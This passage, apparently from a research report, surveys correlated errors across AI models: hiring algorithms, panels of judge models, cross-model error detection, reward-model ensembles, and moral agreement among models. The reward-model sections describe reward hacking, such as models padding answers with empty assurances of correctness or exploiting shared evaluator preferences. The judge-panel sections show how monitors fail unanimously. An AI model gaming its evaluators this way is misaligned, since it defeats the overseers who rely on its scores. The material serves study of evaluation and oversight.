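An employer can discover that it was wrong to reject someone if that person does well elsewhere. In the example with one outstanding candidate, at least one of the two reviewers overlooks her 75% of the time. In two thirds of those cases the other firm hires her, and her work there can reveal the mistake. The shared algorithm overlooks her only 30% of the time, but then neither firm hires her and no evidence of the mistake appears. The algorithm therefore makes fewer individual errors but more that nobody can discover.

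The same gap can affect how companies train new models. For each position, pymetrics uses at least 50 current employees as examples of suitable people. If existing models reject a certain kind of applicant everywhere, few such people will be hired, and later models will have little chance to learn that these applicants can do the job.

Most employers would not know that others had rejected the same person, since decision makers often cannot see each other's decisions, as Toups and colleagues point out. They add that no single decision maker is responsible for people they all fail. Bommasani and colleagues could find such people at pymetrics because they had records from many employers and could rerun the models, but they could not tell which of the rejected applicants would have done well. An employer would have to hire people the models reject to find out. Creel's proposal that firms make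 some of their choices at random could provide this evidence.

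## Panels of AI judges that check other AI systems

AI systems produce far more text than people can review, so developers often use language models, called judge models, to grade or check the output of other models. Judge models score benchmark answers, filter training data, supply rewards during training and monitor deployed systems for bad behaviour. Some developers use a panel of several judges and accept an output if most or all of them approve it. If all the judges make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the panel doesn't catch it.

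### Wrong answers that a model repeats

The simplest check on a language model is to ask it the same question several times. Models choose their words partly at random, so a model that is guessing often gives different answers. But a model can also give the same wrong answer every time. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) calls this a self-consistent error. It counts a wrong default answer as self-consistent if 15 more answers, sampled at random from the same model, all have the same meaning as the default.

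Nine Qwen and Llama models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answered science and trivia questions. The larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. Asking a model the same question again therefore exposes a smaller share of its mistakes when the model is larger.

Researchers often score error detectors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. A detector that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The table shows how well four detectors found the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on science questions.

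| Detector | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Variation among repeated answers | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe of the model's internal activity | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probes of the model and a second model | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Variation was slightly worse than guessing at detecting self-consistent errors, because these errors show no variation while some correct answers do. The best detector gave each answer to a second model and also probed that model's internal activity. In another test, a second model with only 3 billion parameters helped, though a larger one helped more. All the probes needed labelled examples for training.

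A second model helps because it often doesn't repeat the first model's mistake. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model made self-consistent errors. Kim and colleagues found much higher rates on the leaderboards, 42% and 60%, but they counted only questions that both models got wrong, while the 9.6% is a share of all the Qwen model's self-consistent errors, including those on questions that the Llama model got right. The questions given to Qwen and Llama also had no list of options, so there were more possible wrong answers.

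### Cross-model perplexity

A second model can check an answer without writing anything. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and give a probability to each possible next token. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, have a second model read the question and the first model's answer. They then calculate

cross-model perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

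where p is the probability that the second model gave to each token of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.8, its perplexity is 1.25. If the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.02, it is 10. In one of their examples, a Llama model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and a Qwen model gives that year a low probability.

On MMLU, a set of exam questions, cross-model perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty, and it did better for 12 of 15 pairs of models. The improvement was largest for an OLMo model whose own uncertainty scored 0.50, about chance level, while perplexity from a Qwen model of the same size scored 0.90. The method worked well on MMLU even when the second model was not more accurate than the first. On trivia questions, a more accurate second model did help, probably because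 it needs facts that the first model lacks.

The method has limits. When a Qwen model checked a Mistral model with nearly the same accuracy on trivia questions, the Qwen model's perplexity scored 0.42, while the Mistral model's own uncertainty scored 0.85. Gorbett and Jana attribute such failures to errors the two models share. Perplexity can also be high because the second model expected different wording. On school mathematics problems, perplexity scored only 0.62. Having the second model solve each problem and comparing the final answers scored 0.90, but this takes much more computation. All the models in these tests had 8 billion parameters or fewer.

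### Combining repeated answers with other models' answers

Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, combine both kinds of check. They measure how similar a model's repeated answers are to each other and to answers from other models, on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. They then calculate

- own inconsistency = 1 − similarity among the model's own answers
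- cross-model gap = similarity among its own answers − similarity to other models' answers
- total uncertainty = own inconsistency + cross-model gap

Suppose a model's answers have a similarity of 0.95 to each other and 0.55 to those of other models. The model's inconsistency is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05, which looks safe, but the gap between the two similarities is 0.40, which brings the total to 0.45. The total equals 1 minus the similarity to other models' answers, because the similarity among the model's own answers cancels in the sum.

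The researchers tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks, using ten answers per question for each method. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC than the model's own inconsistency on every task. On a set of factual questions, total uncertainty raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was most informative when a model's own answers varied least, which is when asking the same model again fails.

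It worked best when each question had one correct answer. Models can write different but acceptable summaries of the same text, so a large gap does not imply an error. Another language model graded the answers, so the experiment would have counted any mistake it shared with the tested models as a success.

*Teaming LLMs to Detect and Mitigate Hallucinations* (Till, Smeaton and colleagues, 2025) is a larger comparison of teams drawn from 15 models. Each team gave about 40 answers per question. The most common one became the team's answer, and the variety of answers served as a risk score. Among 586 teams of strong, similarly capable models, 92% ranked errors better than their best member did when it supplied all 40 answers. The average improvement was only about 2% over the best member but about 6% over the median member, which is a fairer comparison if nobody knows in advance which model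 is best. Mixing weak models helped less reliably. Till and colleagues suggest that strong models benefit more because their mistakes are less random, so each model repeats its own mistakes.

Other models can also help choose an answer. In *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026), one model wrote 12 solutions to each of 30 problems from a mathematics contest. Choosing its most common answer gave 37% accuracy, and using the model's own scores to choose gave 30%. Choosing the answer that agreed best with models from other companies, which solved the problems separately, gave 57%. No method of choosing among the 12 solutions could have done better, because the remaining problems had no correct solution among them. On GPQA science questions, however, the gain over the most common answer was small and not statistically significant.

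The models in Liu's panel never all gave the same wrong answer on any of 60 contest problems, but they did so on 3% of the GPQA questions and 14% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Liu attributes the last figure to the multiple-choice format. Three models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all agree only once in 81 tries, so chance alone cannot explain the 14%, and the models apparently tended to choose the same wrong options.

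### Nine judges from seven companies

These methods use disagreement as a warning, but people who use panels often take agreement as approval. Kohli measured how reliable that approval is by having nine judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, label 1,000 items from each of three datasets. For MNLI and SNLI, the judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For AlphaNLI, they chose the more plausible of two explanations. A hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took their most common label as the correct answer.

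| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the panel's majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Accuracy of the best single judge | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted accuracy with independent errors | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |
| Effective number of votes, nine judges | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| Effective number of votes, simulated human panel | 5.8 | 4.8 | 4.0 |

The panel beat its best member only on MNLI, by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. But choosing the best judge requires known answers, which people may not have. The human figures come from ten labels drawn at random from the hundred for each item, so they do not describe panels of real people. People's labels also define the correct answers, which may favour the human panel.

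Models from different companies were not much more independent than models from the same company. The three most correlated pairs each paired models from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest error correlation, at 0.60. Keeping only the best judge from each company lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI to 1.9. Asking the judges to reason step by step also lowered it, from 2.2 to 1.9. Rewording the question or changing the order of the labels made almost no difference.

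#### Adjusting for difficult items

Kohli adjusted for the difficulty of the items when predicting the accuracy of independent judges:

1. Sort the items into three groups by how much the human labels varied.
2. Within each group, measure how often each judge gives each label when a particular label is correct.
3. Draw a label for each judge separately from these frequencies and take the majority. Repeat this 10,000 times per item.

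Difficulty measured this way explained only 7% of the 22-point gap on MNLI with three groups, and 13.5% with ten. Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from the models' own results, so a misconception shared by all the models could make an item look hard. Basing the groups on human labels avoids this problem. Some of the remaining gap may still come from difficulty, because an item can be hard for models even if people agree on it, and items within a group can differ in difficulty.

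The human majority is also a questionable answer key for ambiguous sentences. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the MNLI items, but on 22 of these no label had the support of half the people, so some of the supposed errors may be reasonable readings. Ambiguity cannot explain the whole result, because Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses and the correct choice is less ambiguous. The panel was right on 92.7% of those items and the best single judge on 95.5%.

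#### Unanimous votes and better counting

All nine judges gave the same label to 319 of the MNLI items, and 90.9% of those labels were correct. Nine independent judges with the same average accuracy would almost never all agree on a wrong label. Unanimity was still informative, since the majority was right on only 63.1% of the other 681 items. On 22 of those 681, all nine judges were wrong but disagreed on which wrong label, so their disagreement would have warned a user.

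Kohli also tried two other ways of counting votes. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each judge's reliability from the pattern of agreement, without an answer key. It lowered accuracy on MNLI to 70.7%. When most judges share a mistake, this method can treat the judges who avoid the mistake as unreliable. Weighting the judges by their measured accuracy raised accuracy on MNLI only to 72.2%, even though it used known answers. Across all four tests, the two methods recovered at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

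A third method gave less weight to judges whose errors were correlated. It recovered 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lowered accuracy on AlphaNLI from 88.7% to 86.2%. No weighting can help on items where every judge gives the same wrong label. On other items, which judge is right varies, so fixed weights can correct only some of the mistakes.

### Later panels

More recent panels also make correlated errors, but how often they are unanimously wrong varies greatly. In *JuryProbe*, Zhou and Lin (2026) gave three small judges from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families true statements and altered versions with a wrong number or name. To exclude errors that were too hard to spot, they measured unanimous acceptance only on altered statements that GPT-4o had recognised as false. The three judges unanimously accepted 15.9% of those with wrong numbers, about three times the rate expected if their errors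 were independent. For wrong names, the figure was 3.1%, about 18 times the expected rate.

When Zhou and Lin gave the same judges reliable reference texts, the judges no longer accepted any of these false statements unanimously. Without the texts, they had unanimously accepted ten of 190 false scientific claims. Their errors remained somewhat correlated, however, and they accepted more statements that contradicted themselves. Of 300 such statements, a majority of the judges accepted about 1% without references and 14% with them.

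A panel of larger judges, with 27 to 72 billion parameters each, unanimously accepted 21 of the 190 false scientific claims without references, compared with ten for the small judges.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got better results in *SynthAVE*. They gave seven models three different prompts each, and used the resulting 21 judges to check whether product descriptions supported statements such as "the colour is silver". The 21 judges amounted to only about 2.6 effective votes, hardly more than Kohli's nine judges did. Yet the panel was more accurate than any single judge, and an expert who reviewed 100 of its unanimous verdicts found none wrong.

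A sample of 100 without errors is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 3%. The expert also reviewed only verdicts that matched the label from the system that generated the descriptions, so each verdict had a second source of support. The task probably also made errors less likely, because the judges could find the evidence in the description instead of relying on what they had learned in training. Panels with a similar number of effective votes can have very different error rates among their unanimous verdicts.

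Scarinci and colleagues got higher accuracy by varying the model than by varying the prompt. Three models with one prompt each reached 91.8%, while one model with three prompts reached 89.9%. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) report in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* that asking one judge repeatedly helps even less. On a test of choosing the better of two responses, a small Qwen judge was right 46.3% of the time with one vote and 48.2% with five. Votes from the same Qwen model had error correlations of 0.94 or more. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent.

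Using different types of judge may not be enough to prevent shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language models with decision models, which are cheaper and faster, on grading against written criteria. The two types agreed with each other more than with the human labels, and the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. The cause is unclear. The judges may have applied the criteria too literally, avoided top grades or acquired similar tendencies in training, and some of the human raters also disagreed.

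### Why judges overrate similar models

Shared errors can also bias a judge in favour of particular models. Suppose a judge grades a 100-question exam by comparing each answer with its own, and 20 of those are wrong. Models A and B each get 70 questions right, but A shares more of the judge's mistakes, so the judge can give A a higher score.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Model and judge both right | 65 | 56 |
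| Model and judge give the same wrong answer | 12 | 2 |
| Score from the judge | 77 | 58 |
| True score | 70 | 70 |

The judge gives A credit for 12 wrong answers and B for only two. It also marks down correct answers to questions it got wrong itself, so A loses five points and B loses 14. The two models are equally accurate, but their scores differ by 19 points. A judge that reads an argument instead of comparing final answers can make the same mistake if it shares the misconception behind the argument.

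Goel and colleagues found this bias in real judges, which gave higher scores to models that resembled them even after the researchers controlled for the models' accuracy. Kim and colleagues also found that correlated errors distort the grades that models give each other. The effect could be large for the Google and Writer models with nearly identical wrong answers. If one graded the other against its own answers, it would mark almost all of the other's wrong answers as correct.

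This bias extends a better-known one. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* notes earlier findings that judges prefer text they generated themselves. Hiding which model wrote an answer does not remove either bias if the bias comes from the answer's content. A panel can reduce the bias towards models related to one judge, but a model that shares the mistakes of most judges still gets too high a score.

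Judges also share preferences unrelated to content. All nine of Kohli's judges tended to favour the first of two responses, despite instructions warning against it. Yang and colleagues found that one of the stronger judges they tested changed 14.7% of its verdicts when they swapped the order. Developers can detect this bias without an answer key by showing each pair in both orders, but this test does not expose a shared misconception.

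### When models see each other's answers

In multi-agent debate, models read each other's answers and arguments and can then change their own. This can correct a mistake if one model points out something the others can check, such as an arithmetic slip. But a model may also give up a correct answer because the others disagree with it.

Yang and colleagues paired judges for up to three rounds of rebuttals, and their results suggest that weak judges gain the most from debate. When the smallest Qwen judge debated much stronger ones, accuracy rose by 29 to 32 percentage points between the first round and the final decision. It rose by at most 5 points when both judges were strong or came from the same family. A slightly larger Qwen judge and GLM-5.1, the strongest judge, reached 89.7% accuracy together, but GLM-5.1 alone had reached 90.0%. So the weaker judge may simply have adopted the stronger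 one's answers.

Even these gains are uncertain, and Yang and colleagues call the result suggestive. When the software could not read a judge's verdict, it recorded a vote for the first response in the first round and kept the judge's previous verdict in later rounds. The researchers did not save the original replies, so they cannot tell how much of the improvement came from judges whose verdicts only became readable later.

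Two studies from 2025 found less benefit from discussion. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li tested debate separately from the majority vote that usually follows it and found that voting alone accounted for most of the improvement on seven benchmarks. In their mathematical model, debate changes individual opinions but does not make them more accurate on average unless something favours changes towards the right answer. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield found that debate sometimes reduced accuracy, even in groups where strong models outnumbered weak ones. Models often switched from correct to incorrect answers after reading the others' reasoning.

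Conformity also removes the warning that disagreement provides. Suppose one of three models gives the right answer and the other two make the same mistake. The split vote could still flag the question for human review. If the first model then adopts the others' answer, the panel's answer is still wrong, but the vote is now unanimous. Recording each model's answer before the discussion preserves the warning.

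### How much unanimous approval is worth

Disagreement can be good at ranking answers by risk even when unanimous answers are often wrong, as Kohli's results on MNLI show. The panel's majority was wrong on about 280 of the 1,000 items, and the judges had disagreed on about 251 of these. A reviewer who checked every split vote would therefore have found 90% of the errors, but would have had to check 681 items. The other 29 errors were among the 319 unanimous verdicts, so 9% of the unreviewed verdicts would have been wrong.

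An AUROC doesn't measure the share of errors among accepted answers, because it compares wrong answers with right ones regardless of how common each is. That share depends on how often the panel accepts true and false statements, and on how many statements are false. Zhou and Lin's small judges unanimously accepted 27.3% of the true statements and 20.1% of those with altered numbers. If half of all statements are false, 42% of the unanimously accepted ones are false. If only 10% are false, the share is about 8%. Unanimous approval by these judges therefore makes a statement only slightly more likely to be true.

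For altered names, the same panel unanimously accepted 39.4% of the true statements and only 3.5% of the false ones. If 10% of statements are false, a statement that the panel unanimously accepts has about a 1% chance of being false. Unanimous acceptance by the same three judges can therefore be strong evidence for one kind of statement and almost no evidence for another.

Zhou and Lin suggest first testing a panel on labelled examples and, if its judges' errors coincide too often, checking everything it accepts against references. This helps only while the examples resemble the statements the panel has to judge. Their panel passed the test on self-contradictory statements, accepting about 1% of the false ones by majority vote. When they switched to statements containing altered numbers without repeating the test, the false acceptance rate rose to 43%. Repeating the test revealed the problem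 but required labelled examples of the new kind.

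## Optimising against an ensemble of reward models

In most of the cases so far, nobody chose the inputs, such as photographs, exam questions and job applications, for how the ensemble would respond to them. But developers also use ensembles to train language models, and this training is in effect a search for answers that the ensemble scores highly. Errors that all members share may be rare among ordinary answers but common among the answers this search finds.

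A reward model gives an answer a score that is meant to predict how much people would like it. Developers usually make one by fine-tuning a pretrained language model on pairs of answers, with a label showing which answer in each pair people preferred. They use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the user gets the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, developers repeatedly adjust the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

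A reward model's score only approximates what people want. Over-optimisation occurs when more search or training keeps raising the score while the true quality of the answers falls. Researchers also call this reward hacking, because the optimisation exploits the reward model's mistakes.

### How selection favours shared errors

Suppose a language model writes 10,000 candidate answers and five reward models score them from 0 to 10:

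- 8,900 are ordinary answers, which all members score alike and never above 8.
- 1,000 are bad answers on which the members differ. Each member independently has a 50% chance of giving such an answer a 9, and otherwise gives it a 3.
- 100 are bad answers to which every member gives a 9.

Discarding every answer on which the members disagree removes about 938 of the 1,000 disputed answers. About 31 remain because all five members happened to give them a 9, and about 31 more because all five gave them a 3. The share of bad answers falls from 11% to 1.8%, so the filter works well if an answer is then picked at random. However, picking the highest-scoring answer always gives a bad one, because only bad answers score 9.

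About three quarters of these top-scoring answers (100 of 131) come from the group that every member overrates. With ten members, the share would be 99%. With a single reward model, it would be only a sixth, because about 500 of the disputed answers would also score 9. Adding members therefore changes which kind of mistake gets the top score, but doesn't prevent mistakes from getting it.

More search makes this more likely. A single random candidate has a 1% chance of being one of the 100 that every model overrates. Ten candidates have a 10% chance of including one, 100 have a 63% chance, and 500 have a 99% chance. The outcome also depends on the bad answers scoring higher than any good one. If some good answers scored 10, the search would pick those instead.

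### Three ways to combine reward models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) was the first study of ensembles as a defence against this problem in language models. Human ratings are expensive, so the researchers used a method from Gao and colleagues, in which a large "gold" reward model stands in for people's true preferences. The gold model compared pairs of answers, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The researchers then optimised a language model against the small models and used the gold model to check whether the answers had improved. In some experiments they mislabelled 25% of the pairs to mimic human raters, who disagree at about that rate.

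Each ensemble had five members fine-tuned from the same pretrained model, differing only in their random seed for fine-tuning, much like the networks in a deep ensemble. The researchers tried three ways of combining the scores: the mean, the lowest score (the worst case), and the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which penalises disagreement. The table applies these rules to three answers, using half the variance as the penalty.

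| Scores from five members | Mean | Worst case | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7, 7 | 7.0 | 7 | 7.0 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 2 | 7.6 | 2 | 3.7 |
| 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 9.0 | 9 | 9.0 |

If only the answer with five 7s is good, the mean wrongly ranks the disputed answer above it, while the two cautious rules do not. But all three rules wrongly rank the answer with five 9s highest.

In best-of-n selection with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, Coste and colleagues saw no over-optimisation with either cautious rule. Averaging the ensemble's scores led to over-optimisation when some of the labels were wrong. Compared with single reward models, ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% when the labels were correct and 75% when some were wrong.

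Over-optimisation was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the reward as the language model moves away from its original behaviour. Without this penalty, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but did not eliminate it. With a small penalty, they prevented it without making the answers noticeably worse. Preventing it with a single reward model took a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final answers considerably worse.

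This is good evidence that ensembles correct errors that depend on the fine-tuning seed, but the experiment was poorly suited to finding errors that all members share. It treated the gold model's scores as correct, so it could not reveal preferences that the small models had learned from the gold model and that people would reject. And if the wrong labels followed no pattern, the members could not learn a shared false rule from them, whereas they could learn one from human raters who consistently favour long answers.

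### Preferences that every member shares

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, used human preference data and reached a less optimistic conclusion. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, using different random seeds, which also changed the sample of text each model saw. They fine-tuned each one five times for each task, giving 25 reward models per size. These were about equally accurate on familiar data. But when one of them picked the best of several new answers, the others gave its choice lower scores, especially those with a different pretraining seed.

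Ensembles whose members differed from pretraining onwards therefore worked better. With the largest models, best-of-n selection using these ensembles produced summaries of Reddit posts that beat the original language model's 90% of the time. The figure was 87.3% for ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

The researchers picked the winning summaries using a larger reward model trained on the same human preferences as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. When the researchers instead used PaLM 2, a language model not trained on those preferences, they found more over-optimisation in reinforcement learning.

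Even the more diverse ensembles shared preferences that the trained language models came to exploit:

- An assistant trained to be helpful wrote about half of its answers as lists. Only about 8% of the answers in the preference data were lists, and they were equally common among preferred and rejected answers.
- Summaries trained for overall quality doubled in length, and the longest passages they shared with the original post also doubled.
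- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

Human raters slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified this preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that optimisation moves answers into regions far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong way.

A later paper, *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), helps explain why different pretraining matters. It found that reward models keep some of the values of the language model they are built on, even when developers fine-tune them on identical preference data. In one example, two reward models from the same developer scored one-word answers to a question asking what the greatest thing ever is. The one built on Meta's Llama scored versions of "Freedom" highest, and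 the one built on Google's Gemma scored versions of "Love" highest.

In one set of experiments, training on about 100,000 comparisons or more largely removed the difference between reward models built on Llama and Gemma, but both still differed from those built on Alibaba's Qwen. The members of an ensemble built only on Llama would probably agree on the values they inherited from it, while disagreement in a mixed ensemble could expose those values. But the disagreement would not show which values people would endorse.

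### Why averaging leaves the shared bias

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and random noise. Averaging many judges leaves any bias they share, as it does for numerical predictions. Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, proved what this implies for a language model trained on the average. With a KL penalty of strength β, ideal training makes the probability of each answer proportional to

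original probability × exp(score / β)

If the ensemble overrates an answer by 2 points, the answer's probability relative to correctly scored answers is too high by a factor of exp(2/β). That factor is about 7 for β = 1 and 55 for β = 0.5, so weakening the penalty by lowering β greatly increases the effect of an error.

When an ensemble's members are trained independently by the same process, increasing their number n brings the quality of the resulting language model closer to what training on the process's average reward model would give. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Over-optimisation disappears if that average matches people's preferences, but if it is biased, a larger ensemble only reproduces the bias more exactly. Monteiro Paes and colleagues propose this as the explanation for the shared preferences that Eisenstein and colleagues had found.

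Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much a limited search can exploit. Suppose a search picks the answer with the highest average score from K candidates. If the average has normally distributed errors with variance v, and leaving aside any constant error that affects all candidates equally, the ensemble overrates the chosen answer by an expected amount of at most

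√(2v log K)

If each judge's errors have variance s², then v equals s² divided by the effective number of votes. The table shows the limit for 10,000 candidates when s is one point.

| Judges | Error correlation | Limit on expected overrating |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 4.3 points |
| 5 | 0 | 1.9 points |
| 5 | 0.5 | 3.3 points |
| Unlimited | 0.5 | 3.0 points |

When the correlation between the judges' errors is 0.5, increasing the number of judges from five to infinity hardly lowers the limit, while increasing the number of candidates from 10 to 10,000 doubles it. The judges' scores alone are not enough to determine this correlation.

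Afrin and Shihab also had five judges choose among 32 solutions to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Together, the judges chose a correct solution 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No other way of combining the scores, including the worst-case rule and a penalty for uncertainty, did significantly better than the mean. The advantage Coste and colleagues found for cautious rules may therefore not be general. However, the model that wrote the solutions was right only 3% of the time, so the test could easily have missed a small advantage.

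### Language models as judges during training

Developers now often use general language models to supply the reward directly. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a small Qwen model on school mathematics. The reward was the probability an evaluator assigned to the answer being correct. The evaluator did not see the correct answers, but accuracy still rose from about 30% to over 90%, nearly the same as with training on the correct answers.

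With much longer training, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising. The model's solutions filled with empty assurances that the answer had to be correct. The researchers then averaged the judgments of four evaluators: the model itself and models from Meta, Hugging Face and Mistral. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model found forms of argument that most of the evaluators accepted. All the evaluators were fairly small, and the researchers did not try a more cautious rule than averaging, which might have delayed the collapse. The experiment is still direct evidence that using evaluators from different developers does not by itself prevent over-optimisation.

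Including the correct answer in the evaluators' instructions for just 1% of the problems largely prevented the collapse.

Filtering by disagreement can still improve training. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained another small Qwen model to answer medical questions. Two judges scored each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question, and the filter excluded answers from training when the judges strongly disagreed. The table shows scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, where the untrained model scored 0.257.

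| Judges used in training | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.296 | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0.338 | – |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.339 | – |
| Gemini and DeepSeek, mean | 0.307 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini, weighted by confidence | 0.330 | 0.364 |

Each of the two ensembles beat its better judge only with the filter, but the size of the benefit is uncertain. For the medical task, the researchers chose the filter's threshold using 1,000 of the test questions, and only one of the four thresholds beat having no filter on those questions. For science questions, they chose the threshold on a separate set, and the best ensemble's lead over the best single judge was not statistically significant.

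The filter also cannot remove preferences the judges share. The untrained model's answers averaged about 1,600 characters. Liu and colleagues report answer lengths for four single judges, and training with any of them raised the average to between 3,000 and 4,700. When they penalised length during training with GPT-4o mini, the answers stayed short and scored no worse, but this remedy only works for a preference that people have already noticed.

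A shared rubric can cause judges to make the same error. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with one strong judge, then had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 compare its answers with those of the original model. The three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they assessed overall quality without them.

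About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and about 9% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. No humans rated these answers, so the judgments made without rubrics could be wrong too. But the reversal shows that judges from three companies can agree because they all apply the same incomplete standard.

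Stronger judges reduce the problem but still make similar kinds of mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues found that a weak judge wrongly credited about seven times as many criteria as a strong one, but the mix of mistakes was almost the same. For example, both accepted answers that met only part of a criterion or merely mentioned the right topic.

### When the same effect arises elsewhere

Anyone who selects or trains a process on an ensemble's approval, directly or indirectly, can end up selecting for errors that the ensemble's members share. Reinforcement learning and best-of-n selection use approval directly. A developer uses it indirectly by training 20 versions of a model and releasing the one the ensemble scores highest, by rewriting instructions until the ensemble approves the output, or by training a new model on text the ensemble approved. People also select on approval when they keep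 only the arguments that every member accepts.

If the checkers' approval does not influence what the process produces, a random sample of approved answers gives a fair estimate of how often similar approved answers are wrong. Selection can make that estimate far too optimistic. In the example with 10,000 candidates, 1.8% of the answers that passed the filter were bad, but every answer with the highest score was bad. The error rate therefore has to be measured again after selection, using evidence that did not guide the search.

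## How far language models agree on moral questions

Many moral questions have no accepted answer, so researchers can measure how often models agree on them but not how often they share an error. Surveys have found that leading models from different companies give the same verdict on most dilemmas, and that their reasons are more alike than people's are. It is much less clear why the models agree, or whether they would still agree after long reflection.

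### Verdicts on dilemmas

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*, asked 28 models to choose between two actions in each of 1,367 situations. In 687 situations, one action was clearly better (for example, slowing down for a pedestrian instead of hitting them). The other 680 were ambiguous (for example, whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life). The researchers asked every question in six forms because wording can affect a model's answer. They sampled several answers to each form to estimate how often the model chose each action.

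Most models chose the commonsense action in the clear cases and were undecided in the ambiguous ones, which the researchers had chosen because they lacked a clear answer. But a few models had clear preferences even in those. The preferences of OpenAI's GPT-4, two of Anthropic's Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 correlated with each other at 0.75 or higher, but at 0.28 or lower with those of a second group, made up of open models and two models from AI21 Labs. For example, GPT-4, the Claude models and PaLM 2 all favoured refusing to help the mother die and continuing a revolution against an oppressive regime even though some people would be killed. OpenAI models wrote most of the scenarios, so the survey may not represent the dilemmas people face.

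Newer models also agree on most cases. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5. All five gave the same verdict on 79. On the other 21, an average of 5.4 of the ten pairs of models agreed, which corresponds to about 15 four-to-one splits and six three-to-two splits. The disputed cases included torture to find a ticking bomb, editing the genes of embryos, and pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley.

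The figure of 79 probably overstates how much the models agree in general. Half of the scenarios are rewordings or variants of 20 basic cases, and many others are textbook examples whose usual answers the models may have memorised, as Madur notes.

Models agree less about everyday conflicts. *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) tested models on 1,000 posts from an online forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The models could blame the poster, the other person, both or neither, or ask for more information. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 needed more than one round of debate to agree on 24.5% of the posts, and Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 38.5%. Gemini blamed the poster in about a third of cases, far more often than the other two. Five possible verdicts leave more room for disagreement than two, so these results do not contradict Madur's.

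*Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) put 42 broader philosophical questions, with 119 possible positions, to a group of models, which agreed on around half of the positions. Their shared answers describe a complex world, people who are equal and interdependent, and a highest state of consciousness that transcends the ego. No human results exist for this questionnaire, so we cannot tell whether people would agree with each other more than the models do.

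### Preferences that converge with capability

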